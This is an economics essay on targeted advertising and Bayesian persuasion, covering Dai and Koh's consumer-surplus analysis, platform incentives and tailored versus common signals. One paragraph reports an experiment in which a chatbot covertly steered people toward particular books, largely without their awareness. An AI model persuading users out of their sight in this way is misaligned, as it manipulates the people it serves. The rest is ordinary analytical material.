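The designer persuades the 21 percent of consumers with original valuations between 0.061 and 0.266, and all of them buy at a loss. Together they pay 0.055 for products that were worth 0.034 to them, a loss of 0.021, and the worst-off among them loses 0.206 on a single purchase. The lower price does not help them, because without advertising they would not have bought at all.

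The half of the market with valuations above 0.5 saves 0.234 per person, or 0.117 in total. Another 23 percent, with valuations between 0.266 and 0.5, found the old price too high and now gain 0.027 in total. The remaining 6 percent don't buy in either case. Dai and Koh call such plans "necessarily regressive" because they always take from people with lower valuations and give to people with higher ones.

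Markets without targeted advertising can have a similar pattern. Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015) surveys models in which unsophisticated consumers fund generous deals for everyone. With targeting, the persuaded consumers pay the same price as everyone else, but their payments make up for the revenue the seller loses by charging less.

Whether the plan benefits consumers depends partly on how much weight one gives these losses. A less ambitious plan has far fewer losers for each winner.

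| Target price | Share persuaded | Gain to other buyers | Loss to persuaded buyers | Advertising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 0.266 | 0.206 | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

When the price falls from 0.3 to 0.266, the other buyers gain 0.024 and the persuaded buyers lose 0.012, a much worse ratio of gains to losses than the first price cuts produced. A designer who counted losses twice as heavily as gains would aim for a price of 0.289. If losses counted ten times as heavily, the best price would be 0.352, still well below 0.5. Concern for the buyers who lose is therefore a reason to use this kind of persuasion more sparingly, but only something close to a ban on harming anyone would rule it out.

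Some people would support such a ban because the persuaded consumers have not agreed to lose money for others' benefit, and the plan works only if they misjudge what the product is worth to them. On the ex-ante measure, the designer manipulates them to benefit strangers who value the product more, and adding up gains and losses doesn't answer that objection.

A better defence is that the same person may lose in one market and gain in another. Someone who cares little about headphones may care a lot about running shoes. If a designer ran such plans for hundreds of products, and each person's valuations varied independently between them, everyone could expect to gain about 0.123 per product compared with no advertising. People who knew this might accept an occasional bad purchase in exchange for low prices on the things they want most.

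The defence fails if valuations are low because people are poor. The same consumers would then repeatedly value products at just below the price, and would pay for discounts that go to richer people. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) identifies a related conflict when a designer divides buyers into groups and the seller charges each group its own price. Helping buyers with low willingness to pay can mean separating them from those with high willingness to pay, which may let the seller extract more from consumers overall. In that setting, however, no buyer pays more than the product is worth to them, whereas some buyers always do when the seller combines a single price with persuasion.

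### Why uniform persuasion does not lower the price

In the running example, increasing every valuation by d raises the seller's best price from 0.5 to (1 + d)/2. Dai and Koh prove (Proposition 4) that the price rises in any market with an increasing hazard rate. The hazard rate h(x) is the fraction of remaining buyers lost per unit of price increase at a price of x.

Without advertising, the seller sets its price at p₀, where the elasticity of demand, p · h(p), equals 1. If advertising raises every consumer's valuation by d, the consumers who are indifferent about buying at price p are those whose original valuation was p − d. The seller then loses buyers at the rate h(p − d) as it raises the price, which is lower than h(p) because the hazard rate h is increasing. So p · h(p − d) is less than 1 at p₀ and at every lower price, and the seller gains by charging more than p₀.

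Braithwaite showed in 1928 that consumers can gain from such a shift in demand only if the price falls. Here the price rises, so any positive lift reduces ex-ante consumer surplus, and the best uniform plan for consumers is not to advertise.

If the hazard rate is constant, as with exponential demand, a small uniform lift does not change the price, but the new buyers' losses still make consumers worse off in total.

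Without the hazard-rate condition or a similar one, though, a uniform campaign can lower the price. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) showed that when all valuations rise by the same amount, a monopolist always sells more, and any price increase is smaller than the rise in valuations. To show that the price rises at all, they also assumed log-concavity, a condition on the shape of demand.

Suppose 30 percent of consumers value a product at 1 and the other 70 percent value it at 0.25. The seller charges 1 and earns 0.30, since selling to everyone at 0.25 would bring in only 0.25. Then a campaign raises all valuations by 0.1. Charging 1.1 would earn 0.33, but selling to everyone at 0.35 earns 0.35, so the price falls from 1 to 0.35. Measured by their original valuations, consumers with high valuations gain 0.195 in total and the others lose 0.07.

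Targeting still does better in this market. The designer can leave the high valuations unchanged and raise the low ones by just 0.05, so that a price of 0.30 earns the seller the same as a price of 1. Ex-ante consumer surplus is then 0.175 instead of 0.125, and with the running example's cost function the advertising costs 0.0035 instead of 0.02. Proposition 4 is a result about markets where demand thins out smoothly. Where many consumers have valuations just too low for the seller to serve, even untargeted persuasion can make them worth serving and push the price down.

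### Designers with mixed aims

Most real designers would care about both sides of the market. Dai and Koh give consumer surplus a weight of α and producer surplus a weight of 1 − α, and subtract the full cost of advertising. Persuading the consumer at the cutoff then changes the designer's objective by

α(k − p) + (1 − α)p − c(k, p).

The three terms are the buyer's loss, the seller's revenue and the advertising cost. If the seller strictly prefers the designer's price to any higher one, the designer keeps persuading people until the sum of these terms is zero. If the seller is indifferent between that price and a higher one, the sum may be negative at the cutoff, because the designer needs the last buyer to keep the price down. At any price, the cutoff is therefore set either by the sum reaching zero or by the seller's indifference, a relationship known as complementary slackness.

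In the running example, the change from one condition to the other occurs at a weight of about 0.46.

| Weight on consumers (α) | Price | Producer surplus | Ex-ante consumer surplus | Advertising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 0.673 | −0.189 | 0.175 |
| 0.25 | 0.664 | 0.516 | −0.041 | 0.057 |
| 0.4 | 0.465 | 0.382 | 0.102 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.006 |

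Nearly all the movement happens before the designer weighs consumers and the seller equally. From then on, the designer sees no advantage in moving money from buyers to the seller, and a lower price saves on advertising, so the price goes as low as the seller will accept. A designer only has to care about consumers as much as about the seller to run a plan that is good for consumers in total.

Consumers can be worse off even when the price falls. With a weight of 0.4, the price falls from 0.5 to 0.465, but ex-ante consumer surplus also falls, from 0.125 to 0.102, because the designer persuades many more people than needed to produce that price cut.

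### Whether a platform would choose such a plan

The seller would not choose the consumers' plan, since its own plan nearly doubles its net profit. A platform has more reason to, if it needs consumers to visit. Dai and Koh model a platform whose potential users differ in how well they could do elsewhere. Users join if they expect more surplus on the platform, and discover their valuations only after joining. The platform sells the seller an advertising plan, and the seller then sets its price. If H(CS) is the share of consumers who join when expected consumer surplus is CS, the platform chooses the plan that maximizes

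H(CS) × (producer surplus − advertising cost),

with both amounts measured per user. It can charge the seller up to what the seller gains compared with not advertising.

How well this protects consumers depends on their alternatives. The table applies the model to the running example, using ex-ante consumer surplus.

| What consumers could get elsewhere | Price | Consumer surplus per user | Revenue minus advertising cost, per user |
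|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.370 |
| Nothing | 0.586 | 0 | 0.438 |
| Joining does not depend on the plan | 0.820 | −0.189 | 0.498 |

When consumers have good alternatives, the platform chooses almost exactly the plan that a consumer advocate would choose. Half of consumers would join without advertising, and 99 percent join with the plan. The seller still earns 0.25 per user, but from nearly twice as many users, so it is willing to pay for advertising that lowers its own price. When the alternatives are weaker, the platform offers consumers just enough surplus to bring everyone in and keeps the rest for itself and the seller. Even consumers with no alternative have some protection, because they would stay away from the platform if they expected to lose by joining.

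All of this requires consumers to know the plan before they join and the platform to stick to it. But Dai and Koh describe consumers joining before the platform offers its plan. Once they have joined, the seller's own plan is the most profitable, and nothing in a single round stops the platform from choosing it. The formula therefore applies to a platform that can commit to a plan, or one that deals with the same users often enough to care about its reputation.

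Users may also fail to notice that the platform is persuading them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot steered people towards particular books, largely without their awareness. When participants later learned what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points. They may have liked the books, in which case they had not bought at a loss. But if they had made a mistake, most of them did not recognize it even after an explanation, and people won't leave a platform over a loss they don't recognize.

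Evidence from Facebook also suggests that advertising has little effect on whether people want to use a platform. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) studied an experiment that kept ads out of a random group of users' news feeds for years. Among the 53,083 users studied, those who saw ads valued access to Facebook about as much as those who did not. The researchers, four of whom work for Facebook's owner, Meta, conclude that the harm from ads may be small or that benefits may offset it. Another possibility is that users don't connect a disappointing purchase with the platform that encouraged it. Whichever explanation is right, a change in advertising of this size would drive few users away.

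The experiment could not detect the effect on prices that matters most in the model, because a user without advertisements faces the same prices as everyone else. Removing one person's advertisements removes the persuasion but not the change in price. Consumers deciding whether to join a platform are often in the same position. If the seller charges one price everywhere, someone who stays off the platform still pays the high price that the seller's plan produces. Under the consumers' plan, that person could get the low price with no risk of persuasion. Consumers' freedom to leave therefore limits the platform's ability to raise prices only where the price on the platform differs from the price elsewhere.

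## If advertising makes the product more enjoyable

In the running example, the consumers' plan lowers the price to 0.266 by persuading a fifth of the market to buy at a loss. These buyers lose only under the ex-ante measure, which uses their valuations before advertising. If advertising adds real enjoyment, the right measure is ex-post consumer surplus, which uses final valuations, and no persuaded buyer loses. A designer working for consumers then has another reason to advertise, because raising a buyer's valuation is a benefit in itself.

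### The seller's campaigns at final valuations

The seller cares only about revenue and advertising cost, so how we measure consumer surplus does not affect what it does. Its uniform campaign raises ex-post consumer surplus from 0.125 to 0.163, while its targeted campaign lowers it to 0.016.

The uniform campaign raises the price by only half as much as it raises valuations, so existing buyers gain 0.071 each and new buyers gain a little too. On the ex-post measure, no consumer loses from a uniform lift because, as Baldenius and Reichelstein showed, the price always rises by less than the lift. A campaign that multiplies all valuations by the same factor raises ex-post surplus by that factor.

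A uniform seller gives away this enjoyment because it cannot persuade consumers with valuations near the price to buy without also raising the valuations of those far above it. A targeting seller gives none of it away. Without advertising, someone with a valuation of 0.7 pays 0.5 and keeps a surplus of 0.2. The targeted campaign raises that person's valuation by 0.12 and the price by 0.32, which leaves no surplus. Someone with a valuation of 0.9 sees no advertising and pays 0.32 more.

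The sum of ex-post consumer surplus and the seller's net profit is still largest with targeting. It is 0.375 without advertising, 0.449 with the uniform campaign and 0.514 with the targeted one. This ranking is the reverse of the one at original valuations. But the seller captures all of the 0.139 that targeting adds over no advertising, and takes another 0.109 from consumers.

### The best increase for each consumer

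Now suppose the designer maximizes ex-post consumer surplus minus advertising cost. Dai and Koh's Theorem 2 describes the best plan for this designer. Like Theorem 1, it also applies to many other aims. The plan balances what each consumer gains from advertising against the risk that the seller will raise its price.

The starting point is the "locally greedy map", which gives the best final valuation for each consumer if the price stays fixed at p. For a designer who gives consumers a weight of α and the seller a weight of 1 − α, it picks the final valuation y, no lower than the original x, that maximizes

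(1 − α)p + α(y − p) − c(x, y)

if the consumer buys, and leaves x alone if no purchase is worth its cost. When α is 0, valuations above the price are worth nothing to the designer, and the result is the seller's own plan. When α is 1, a lift of t in the running example adds t to a buyer's surplus and costs 2t². The best lift is 1/4, which yields a net gain of 1/8. A consumer who starts below the price is worth persuading only if this gain covers the shortfall, so the map leaves out anyone who starts more than 1/8 below the price.

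The designer can't simply apply this map. With a target price of 0.25, it would add 0.25 to every valuation above 0.125. The seller would then charge 0.625 and earn 0.39, instead of charging 0.25 and earning about 0.22.

### The ceiling and the buyers who hold the price down

To prevent this, the designer limits how far each valuation can rise. Suppose the seller earns pq at the target price p, where q is the share who buy. If the designer raises a consumer from x to y and keeps everyone in their original order, all consumers who started above x also end up at y or higher. The seller could then charge y and sell to a share 1 − F(x) of the market. This is no more profitable than the target price if

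y ≤ pq / [1 − F(x)].

The demand curve along this ceiling is unit-elastic, meaning that price times quantity is the same at every point on it. As before, a seller that earns the same at several prices picks the lowest.

The ceiling is higher when more people buy at the target price, so the designer may persuade consumers whose purchases are not worthwhile on their own. The revenue from these consumers keeps the low price profitable and lets the designer raise other buyers' valuations further.

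As published, Theorem 2 has three parts:

- consumers below a cutoff see no advertising and do not buy;
- consumers above the cutoff whom the greedy map would leave out rise to exactly p;
- all other consumers rise to the greedy valuation or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

Dai and Koh apply this in their Example 2 to evenly spread valuations, with the same cost as in the running example. The best target price is 0.25 and everyone buys, so the seller earns 0.25, as it would without advertising. The ceiling is 0.25/(1 − x), which stays below the greedy valuation of x + 0.25 until x reaches 0.75. Consumers with x above 0.75 get the full lift of 0.25.

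Advertising cannot raise the valuation of the consumer at 0.5 without exceeding the ceiling. The seller already earns 0.25 without advertising by charging 0.5, and raising this consumer's valuation even slightly would make a price just above 0.5 more profitable than the target.

Even the consumer who starts at zero is worth including. Because the seller's revenue stays at 0.25, each extra buyer raises total consumer surplus by their full final valuation, partly through their own surplus and partly by lowering the price for everyone else. This last buyer adds 0.25, which exceeds the cost of 0.125. On the ex-ante measure the same sale would add nothing, so the plan based on that measure stops at 0.061.

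### A correction for the lowest valuations

The published map is not quite optimal for consumers whose initial valuations are below 0.125. It raises all of them to exactly 0.25 because persuading them is not worthwhile on its own. But the plan requires them to buy anyway, so the seller should compare only final valuations at or above the price.

If a consumer's original valuation is 0.1, raising it to 0.25 costs 0.045 and leaves no surplus, for a net result of −0.045. Raising it to the ceiling of 0.278 costs 0.063 but gives the consumer a surplus of 0.028, for a net of about −0.035. The seller has no reason to raise its price, since it earns exactly 0.25 at every price along the ceiling. The same improvement is possible for every consumer whose original valuation is between 0 and 0.125.

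The proof contains the same slip. It assumes that the price is the best valuation between the price and the ceiling whenever the greedy map recommends no advertising, and this need not be true. The repair is to use the best valuation for a consumer who is certain to buy, which is x + 0.25 in the example. Only buyers for whom this falls short of the price should rise to exactly the price, and here there are none. The corrected plan looks like this for five consumers:

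| Original valuation | Best valuation for a certain buyer | Ceiling | Final valuation | Surplus at a price of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.950 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 1.150 | 2.500 | 1.150 | 0.900 |

The correction raises ex-post consumer surplus net of advertising cost from 0.3260 to 0.3266 and does not change the price or the number of buyers. Letting the seller earn slightly more than 0.25 would not help buyers. It would raise the ceiling, but each extra unit of revenue would add only about 0.93 to their final valuations net of advertising cost, while they would pay the full unit.

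The slip is in the September 2025 full text. Dai's web page, *Yifan Dai*, also lists an extended abstract of the paper in the proceedings of EC'26, a conference on economics and computation.

Including the best uniform plan for a designer who counts the advertising cost, a lift of 1/15, the results for the running example are:

| Plan | Price | Share who buy | Ex-post consumer surplus | Ex-ante consumer surplus | Advertising cost |
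|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Seller's uniform plan | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.163 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| Seller's targeted plan | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.016 | −0.189 | 0.175 |
| Best uniform plan for consumers, ex-post | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.142 | 0.107 | 0.009 |
| Best targeted plan for consumers, ex-ante | 0.266 | 0.939 | 0.269 | 0.248 | 0.006 |
| Best targeted plan for consumers, ex-post (corrected) | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.051 |

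The two targeted plans for consumers have almost the same price. They differ mainly in how much they spend on people who would buy anyway. The ex-ante plan spends nothing on them, while the ex-post plan spends most of its budget raising their valuations.

### Changed tastes or a changed product

The ex-post measure compares what consumers thought of their purchases before the campaign with what they think afterwards. Dixit and Norman instead applied a single set of tastes to both situations. The table shows how each of the seller's campaigns changes consumer surplus compared with no advertising.

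| Tastes used | Uniform campaign | Targeted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Original tastes throughout | −0.043 | −0.314 |
| Persuaded tastes throughout | −0.033 | −0.160 |
| Original tastes before, persuaded tastes after (ex-post measure) | +0.038 | −0.109 |

The uniform campaign helps consumers only if the change in tastes itself counts as a benefit. It hurts them when measured by either fixed set of tastes. Anyone who says the campaign helps consumers therefore has to argue that advertising changed what buyers receive and not just their opinion of it. This is plausible for a running shoe whose association with an athlete is part of the pleasure of wearing it. It is much less plausible when a high recommended price has made the same shoe seem more valuable. The targeted campaign hurts consumers in all three rows, so the verdict on it doesn't depend on this argument.

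One argument for accepting persuaded preferences is that almost all preferences come from outside. Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1961 reply to Galbraith that few people would want music or literature if nobody had produced any, yet those wants are still important. This refutes the claim that a want matters only if it arises unprompted, but it doesn't show that a particular advertisement added enjoyment. For example, a person can fully embrace their taste for comfortable shoes and still be wrong about how comfortable a particular pair is.

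Experience can expose such mistakes, though not reliably. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, an economic model of online platforms, uses the term "glossiness" for features that make a product seem better than it is. Users slowly learn the true quality of the products they are offered, while AI helps the platform identify which ones are glossy. In the model, AI benefits users if glossiness wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts. Regret after a purchase is therefore evidence for the ex-ante measure, but a lack of regret is weak evidence for the ex-post one, because the buyer may still be mistaken about the product.

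Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), a founding work of behavioural welfare economics, offers a way to judge welfare when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. It treats the presentation as separate from the options. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, however they are presented. For the consumer whose valuation advertising raises from 0.4 to 0.7, buying is unambiguously good at a price of 0.3 and unambiguously bad at 0.8. At 0.6 the consumer would buy after seeing the advertisement but not before, so their choices do not show whether buying makes them better off. The gain lies between −0.2 (ex ante) and 0.1 (ex post).

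Bernheim and Rangel narrow the range by discarding choices made under conditions where other evidence indicates that the person misunderstood the options. If the advertisement misled the consumer, the rule discards the choice made after seeing it and keeps the ex-ante measure. If the advertisement pointed out a real advantage that the consumer had overlooked, the rule discards the earlier choice instead. This is better than always trusting the first preference or always trusting the last, but it requires evidence about how people came to their choices. Without that evidence, the range is widest where persuasion is strongest.

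The approach also depends on deciding what counts as presentation. If the athlete's image is part of the shoe, then a shoe with the image and a shoe without it are different products, and a consumer who values the first more is not being inconsistent. An analyst cannot tell from choice data alone whether the image is part of the product or part of its presentation.

### Choosing a plan without knowing which measure is right

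A designer may be unsure whether advertising deceives people or makes them happier, which is a question of fact. Or the designer may know exactly how advertising changes preferences but be unsure whether satisfying the new preferences makes people better off, which is a question of ethics. Dai and Koh consider two ways of choosing a plan under either kind of uncertainty.

The first is to take expectations. If the designer gives the ex-ante measure a probability of β, the plan should maximize

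β × ex-ante surplus + (1 − β) × ex-post surplus − advertising cost.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach to ethical uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Both measures here are in money, which weakens the common objection that rival moral theories may have no shared scale. The formula also applies when there is no uncertainty and a known fraction 1 − β of the added valuation is real enjoyment.

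In the running example, even odds cut the best lift for a consumer who is certain to buy from 1/4 to 1/8. The price stays at 0.25 and everyone still buys, but the designer spends less than half as much on advertising as under the ex-post plan. Consumers whose valuations start below 0.125 are now raised to exactly the price, because a lift of 1/8 would leave them short of it. The designer starts to leave out the lowest valuations and accept a higher price only when β exceeds about 0.54.

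The second approach is a cautious rule called max-min, which chooses the plan with the best worst case. Advertising in this model never lowers a valuation, so ex-ante surplus is never higher than ex-post surplus. The worst case is therefore always that the ex-ante measure is right, and the rule selects the ex-ante plan however unlikely that measure is to be right.

| Plan | Consumer surplus minus advertising cost, if ex-ante is right | If ex-post is right | Average at even odds |
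|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante plan (max-min) | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.253 |
| Even-odds plan | 0.226 | 0.317 | 0.272 |
| Ex-post plan | 0.199 | 0.327 | 0.263 |

The max-min plan does 0.016 better than the even-odds plan if advertising is manipulation and 0.053 worse if it adds enjoyment. Someone who considers both possibilities realistic would choose max-min only if they were strongly averse to the worst case. The case for caution is stronger when the designer stands to gain from believing that its advertising makes people happy, as a platform that sells advertising does, because its estimate of β is then hard to trust.

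## Tailored and common signals in Bayesian persuasion

In Bayesian persuasion, the seller can change only what people know, so there is no need to choose between ex-ante and ex-post surplus. Consumer surplus is the product's expected value to its buyers minus the price. Targeting here means giving different consumers different information about the product.

### Persuading someone who knows the persuader's motive

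Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce their model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation the judge never convicts, and with a conclusive one the judge convicts only the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It then points to guilt in 60 percent of cases, and the judge convicts in all of them because half of those defendants are guilty. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, but still cannot do better than to follow its result.

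The prosecutor commits to the investigation in advance, and the judge's beliefs average to the starting belief, or prior. Here the belief in guilt becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct updating imposes no other restriction. With the right signal, the persuader can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, and so can choose the beliefs first and work out the messages afterwards.

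A graph of the persuader's payoff against the receiver's belief shows the best choice. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. A signal that splits the receiver's belief between two points gives the persuader the average of the payoffs at those points, which lies on the straight line between them. The most the persuader can get from any prior is therefore the height, at that prior, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. The prosecutor's envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, so at a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6. If the payoff graph is concave, the persuader gains nothing from providing information, and if it is convex, full disclosure is best.

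The assumption that a seller can commit is easiest to defend where consumers see both the test and its result, as with a test drive or a limited trial version of software. Dughmi and Xu (2016) add in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who deals with people repeatedly has to protect its credibility, which can have the same effect as commitment. The assumption is harder to defend for tailored messages, because the recipient sees the message but not the rule that produced it. A seller that cannot commit never does better than one that can, so the model gives an upper limit on what a seller can achieve through information alone.

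### Two types of consumer and one price

Suppose a product suits each consumer with probability 0.3 and is worth 1 more to them if it does. Half the consumers are keen and get a further 0.3 from the product whether or not it suits them. The other half are sceptics, who get a further 0.1. Production is free and the price is always 0.7, perhaps because the seller has to charge the manufacturer's list price. A keen consumer buys if they think the product has at least a 0.4 chance of suiting them, and a sceptic needs at least 0.6, so nobody buys without more information.

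A common signal follows the same rule for everyone. The seller's revenue per consumer is 0 if beliefs are below 0.4. It is 0.35 for beliefs from 0.4 up to 0.6, where only keen consumers buy, and 0.7 from 0.6 upward, where sceptics buy too. The concave envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 0.7 at a belief of 0.6, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.35. To earn this, the seller gives good news to every consumer whom the product suits and to two in seven of the others. Half of all consumers then hear good news, believe there is a 0.6 chance that the product suits them, and buy. If the seller raised beliefs only to 0.4, it could give good news to 75 percent of consumers, but only the keen ones would buy, and sales would fall to 37.5 percent of consumers.

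If the seller can tell the types apart, it can solve the problem separately for each. Sceptics get the same signal as before. Keen consumers now get good news whenever the product suits them and nine times in fourteen when it doesn't, so 75 percent of them buy, believing with probability 0.4 that the product suits them.

| Information | Share who buy | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Gains from trade |
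|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 0.300 | 0.2100 | 0.150 | 0.3600 |
| Seller's best common signal | 0.500 | 0.3500 | 0.050 | 0.4000 |
| Seller's best tailored signals | 0.625 | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Targeting increases the gains from trade by 0.0375, because more people get a product that costs nothing to make and is worth something even to those it doesn't suit. But the seller gains 0.0875, so consumers lose all of the 0.05 they had under the common signal.

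Only the keen consumers lose from tailoring, because they no longer benefit from good news that has to be reliable enough to convince sceptics. They would buy at a belief of 0.4, but under the common signal their belief after good news is 0.6, so they keep a surplus of 0.2 on each purchase.

The protection exists only if the seller finds it worthwhile to persuade sceptics. If more than two thirds of consumers were keen, the best common signal would already aim at a belief of 0.4, and consumers would have no surplus to lose. If four in five were keen, for example, tailoring would raise sales from 60 to 70 percent by selling to sceptics, and nobody would be worse off.

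Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that the consumer loses all surplus when there is a single consumer and the price is given. They describe a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car is not for them. This makes his encouragement credible to the remaining buyers, ideally just credible enough that they buy.

At a given price, no signal can leave consumers who update correctly worse off on average than no information would, because they can always ignore the signal. By contrast, in the model where advertising changes valuations directly, the seller's targeted campaign reduced ex-ante consumer surplus to −0.189. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, limited rationality may be the reason.

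### When the price cannot respond

Full information is best for consumers in this market and gives them a surplus of 0.15. At a fixed price, what one consumer learns doesn't affect anyone else, and better information never makes a person's own decision worse on average. Full disclosure is therefore best for both keen consumers and sceptics. The ability to target them separately lets a seller take more from consumers here, but it doesn't help a designer working on their behalf.

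The advocate's choice reduces efficiency somewhat. At a price of 0.7, people who learn that the product doesn't suit them stop buying it, although it is worth 0.1 or 0.3 to them and costs nothing to produce. The gains from trade are 0.36 with full information, compared with 0.4375 under the seller's tailored signals.

The case for full information weakens if the seller sets the price after consumers have learned about the product. With full information, the seller's best price is 1.1. Only the 30 percent whom the product suits buy it, and consumer surplus is just 0.03. With no information, keen consumers would pay 0.6 and sceptics 0.4, so the seller charges 0.4, everyone buys and consumer surplus is 0.1. Consumers are better off without information because their valuations are then closer together, which makes a low price more profitable for the seller.

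When the price responds to what consumers learn, information given to some consumers changes what others pay. A designer therefore has a reason to shape the whole distribution of valuations, and the ability to target can help consumers, as it does under the consumers' plan in Dai and Koh's model.

### Asking consumers for their type

The seller doesn't have to know whether the product suits a particular consumer, as long as it can offer a test that would reveal this. But to tailor the test, it has to know how convinced that consumer must be before buying. For a common signal, it only needs to know the proportions of keen consumers and sceptics. In the example, the seller would pay at most 0.0875 per consumer for data that lets it tell the two groups apart.

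A seller without the data might ask consumers their type and offer each one the signal designed for the type they report. A keen consumer who answers honestly gets good news that is only just reliable enough to act on, and keeps no surplus. One who poses as a sceptic gets more reliable news and keeps an average surplus of 0.1. All the keen consumers therefore say they are sceptics, and the seller ends up using the common signal.

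The seller could discourage keen consumers from posing as sceptics by giving them a better signal, but this reduces sales. A keen consumer posing as a sceptic would gain at least 0.2 from each purchase a sceptic would make. To remove the incentive to lie, the seller has to keep a keen consumer's probability of buying at or below 0.75 minus half a sceptic's. Sceptics buy with a probability of at most 0.5. At that maximum, keen consumers also buy with a probability of at most 0.5, so total sales are no higher than the 50 percent achieved with the common signal. Selling less to sceptics reduces the total.

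This holds well beyond the example. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that a sender who asks receivers for their type can achieve nothing that one common signal could not. The main result holds under these conditions:

- the receiver chooses between two actions, such as buying and not buying;
- the receiver's payoff from acting is linear in the unknown state, which here is whether the product suits them;
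- the receiver's private type is independent of that state;
- the sender cares about a weighted combination of the receiver's action and the receiver's payoff;
- the sender controls only information, and cannot offer payments or discounts in return for an answer.

The proof uses the relationship between a consumer's expected surplus and their threshold, the lowest belief at which they buy. For any one signal and any fixed way of responding to it, surplus plotted against the threshold is a straight line. Consumers who can choose among several signals pick the one that is best for them, so their surplus follows the highest of several lines, which is a convex curve. This curve must lie between the surplus from no information and the surplus from full information. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single common signal can produce any convex curve within these bounds. The slope of the curve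 determines how often each type buys, so the sender's payoff is the same with the common signal as when consumers choose among several.

The equivalence can fail with more than two actions, as Kolotilin and colleagues show in a supplement to the article. A shopper choosing between no subscription, a basic one and a premium one cares about two dividing lines, and different shoppers draw them in different places. A menu of signals can inform each shopper about only their own lines. To serve everyone as well, a common signal would have to reveal all the lines to everybody, which may be more than the seller wants some shoppers to know. The equivalence can also fail with two actions if the state has at least three possible values and payoffs are not linear in it. When there are only two possible states, as in the example, it always holds.

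The result also holds when consumers find it costly to pay attention. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, Dall'Ara (2024) lets each receiver choose how much effort to put into noticing the signal, at a cost that only the receiver knows. For any menu of signals, a single signal can lead each type to make the same effort and take the same action as it would under the menu. The advantage of targeting thus depends on the seller observing something about consumers that they wouldn't truthfully reveal if asked.

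### Guessing and learning what consumers need to hear

A seller that knows how thresholds are distributed can find its best common signal from the concave envelope. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who does not know the distribution. They measure the sender's regret, which is the probability of a sale it could have achieved if it knew the receiver's preferences, minus the probability it actually achieves. If those preferences could be anything and there are many possible states, no signal gives a useful guarantee. But if the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states, as when everyone prefers higher quality, it can keep its regret to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are.

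In the example, the smallest regret the seller can guarantee is exactly 1/e. To achieve it, the seller gives conclusive bad news with probability 0.37 and otherwise spreads consumers' beliefs between 0.3 and 0.82. Consumers with a threshold of 0.4 then buy with probability 0.38 instead of 0.75, and consumers with a threshold of 0.6 buy with probability 0.13 instead of 0.5. Average sales are about 26 percent, roughly half of what the best common signal achieves. The seller loses these sales by guarding against every possible threshold, when a little market research would reveal that there are only two.

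Babichenko and colleagues also prove that the sender cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the sales it could have made with full knowledge. With two possible states, the best fraction it can guarantee is 1/(1 + ln(1/prior)). This is 45 percent at the prior of 0.3, but 13 percent if the product suits one consumer in a thousand.

Most sellers meet many customers and can learn from them. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, consider a platform whose customers also read a review site. The platform knows whether the product is good but not what each customer has read, and it observes only whether they buy. A customer who has read a bad review needs more convincing, so the effective threshold varies by customer.

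Their algorithm varies how convincing the platform's own message is and looks for jumps in the share of customers who buy. Each jump happens when readers of one more kind of review become willing to buy, and its size shows how common that kind of review is. In the example with keen consumers and sceptics, sales would jump by half the market at a belief of 0.4 and again at 0.6. After this exploration, the platform settles on one signal.

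Over T customers, the platform's total shortfall grows no faster than T to the power of 3/4, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per customer therefore takes about sixteen times as many customers. The result applies to customers with two options and a review site whose reliability never changes. The platform must also know how customers value the product and how many kinds of review there are. Computing the final signal can take exponential time.

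This shortfall is measured against a platform that knows how common each kind of review is but not what each customer has read. Learning of this kind brings a seller up to its best common signal, which is worth 0.35 in the example. To earn the other 0.0875, the seller needs information about individual consumers before they decide.

### When consumers compare messages

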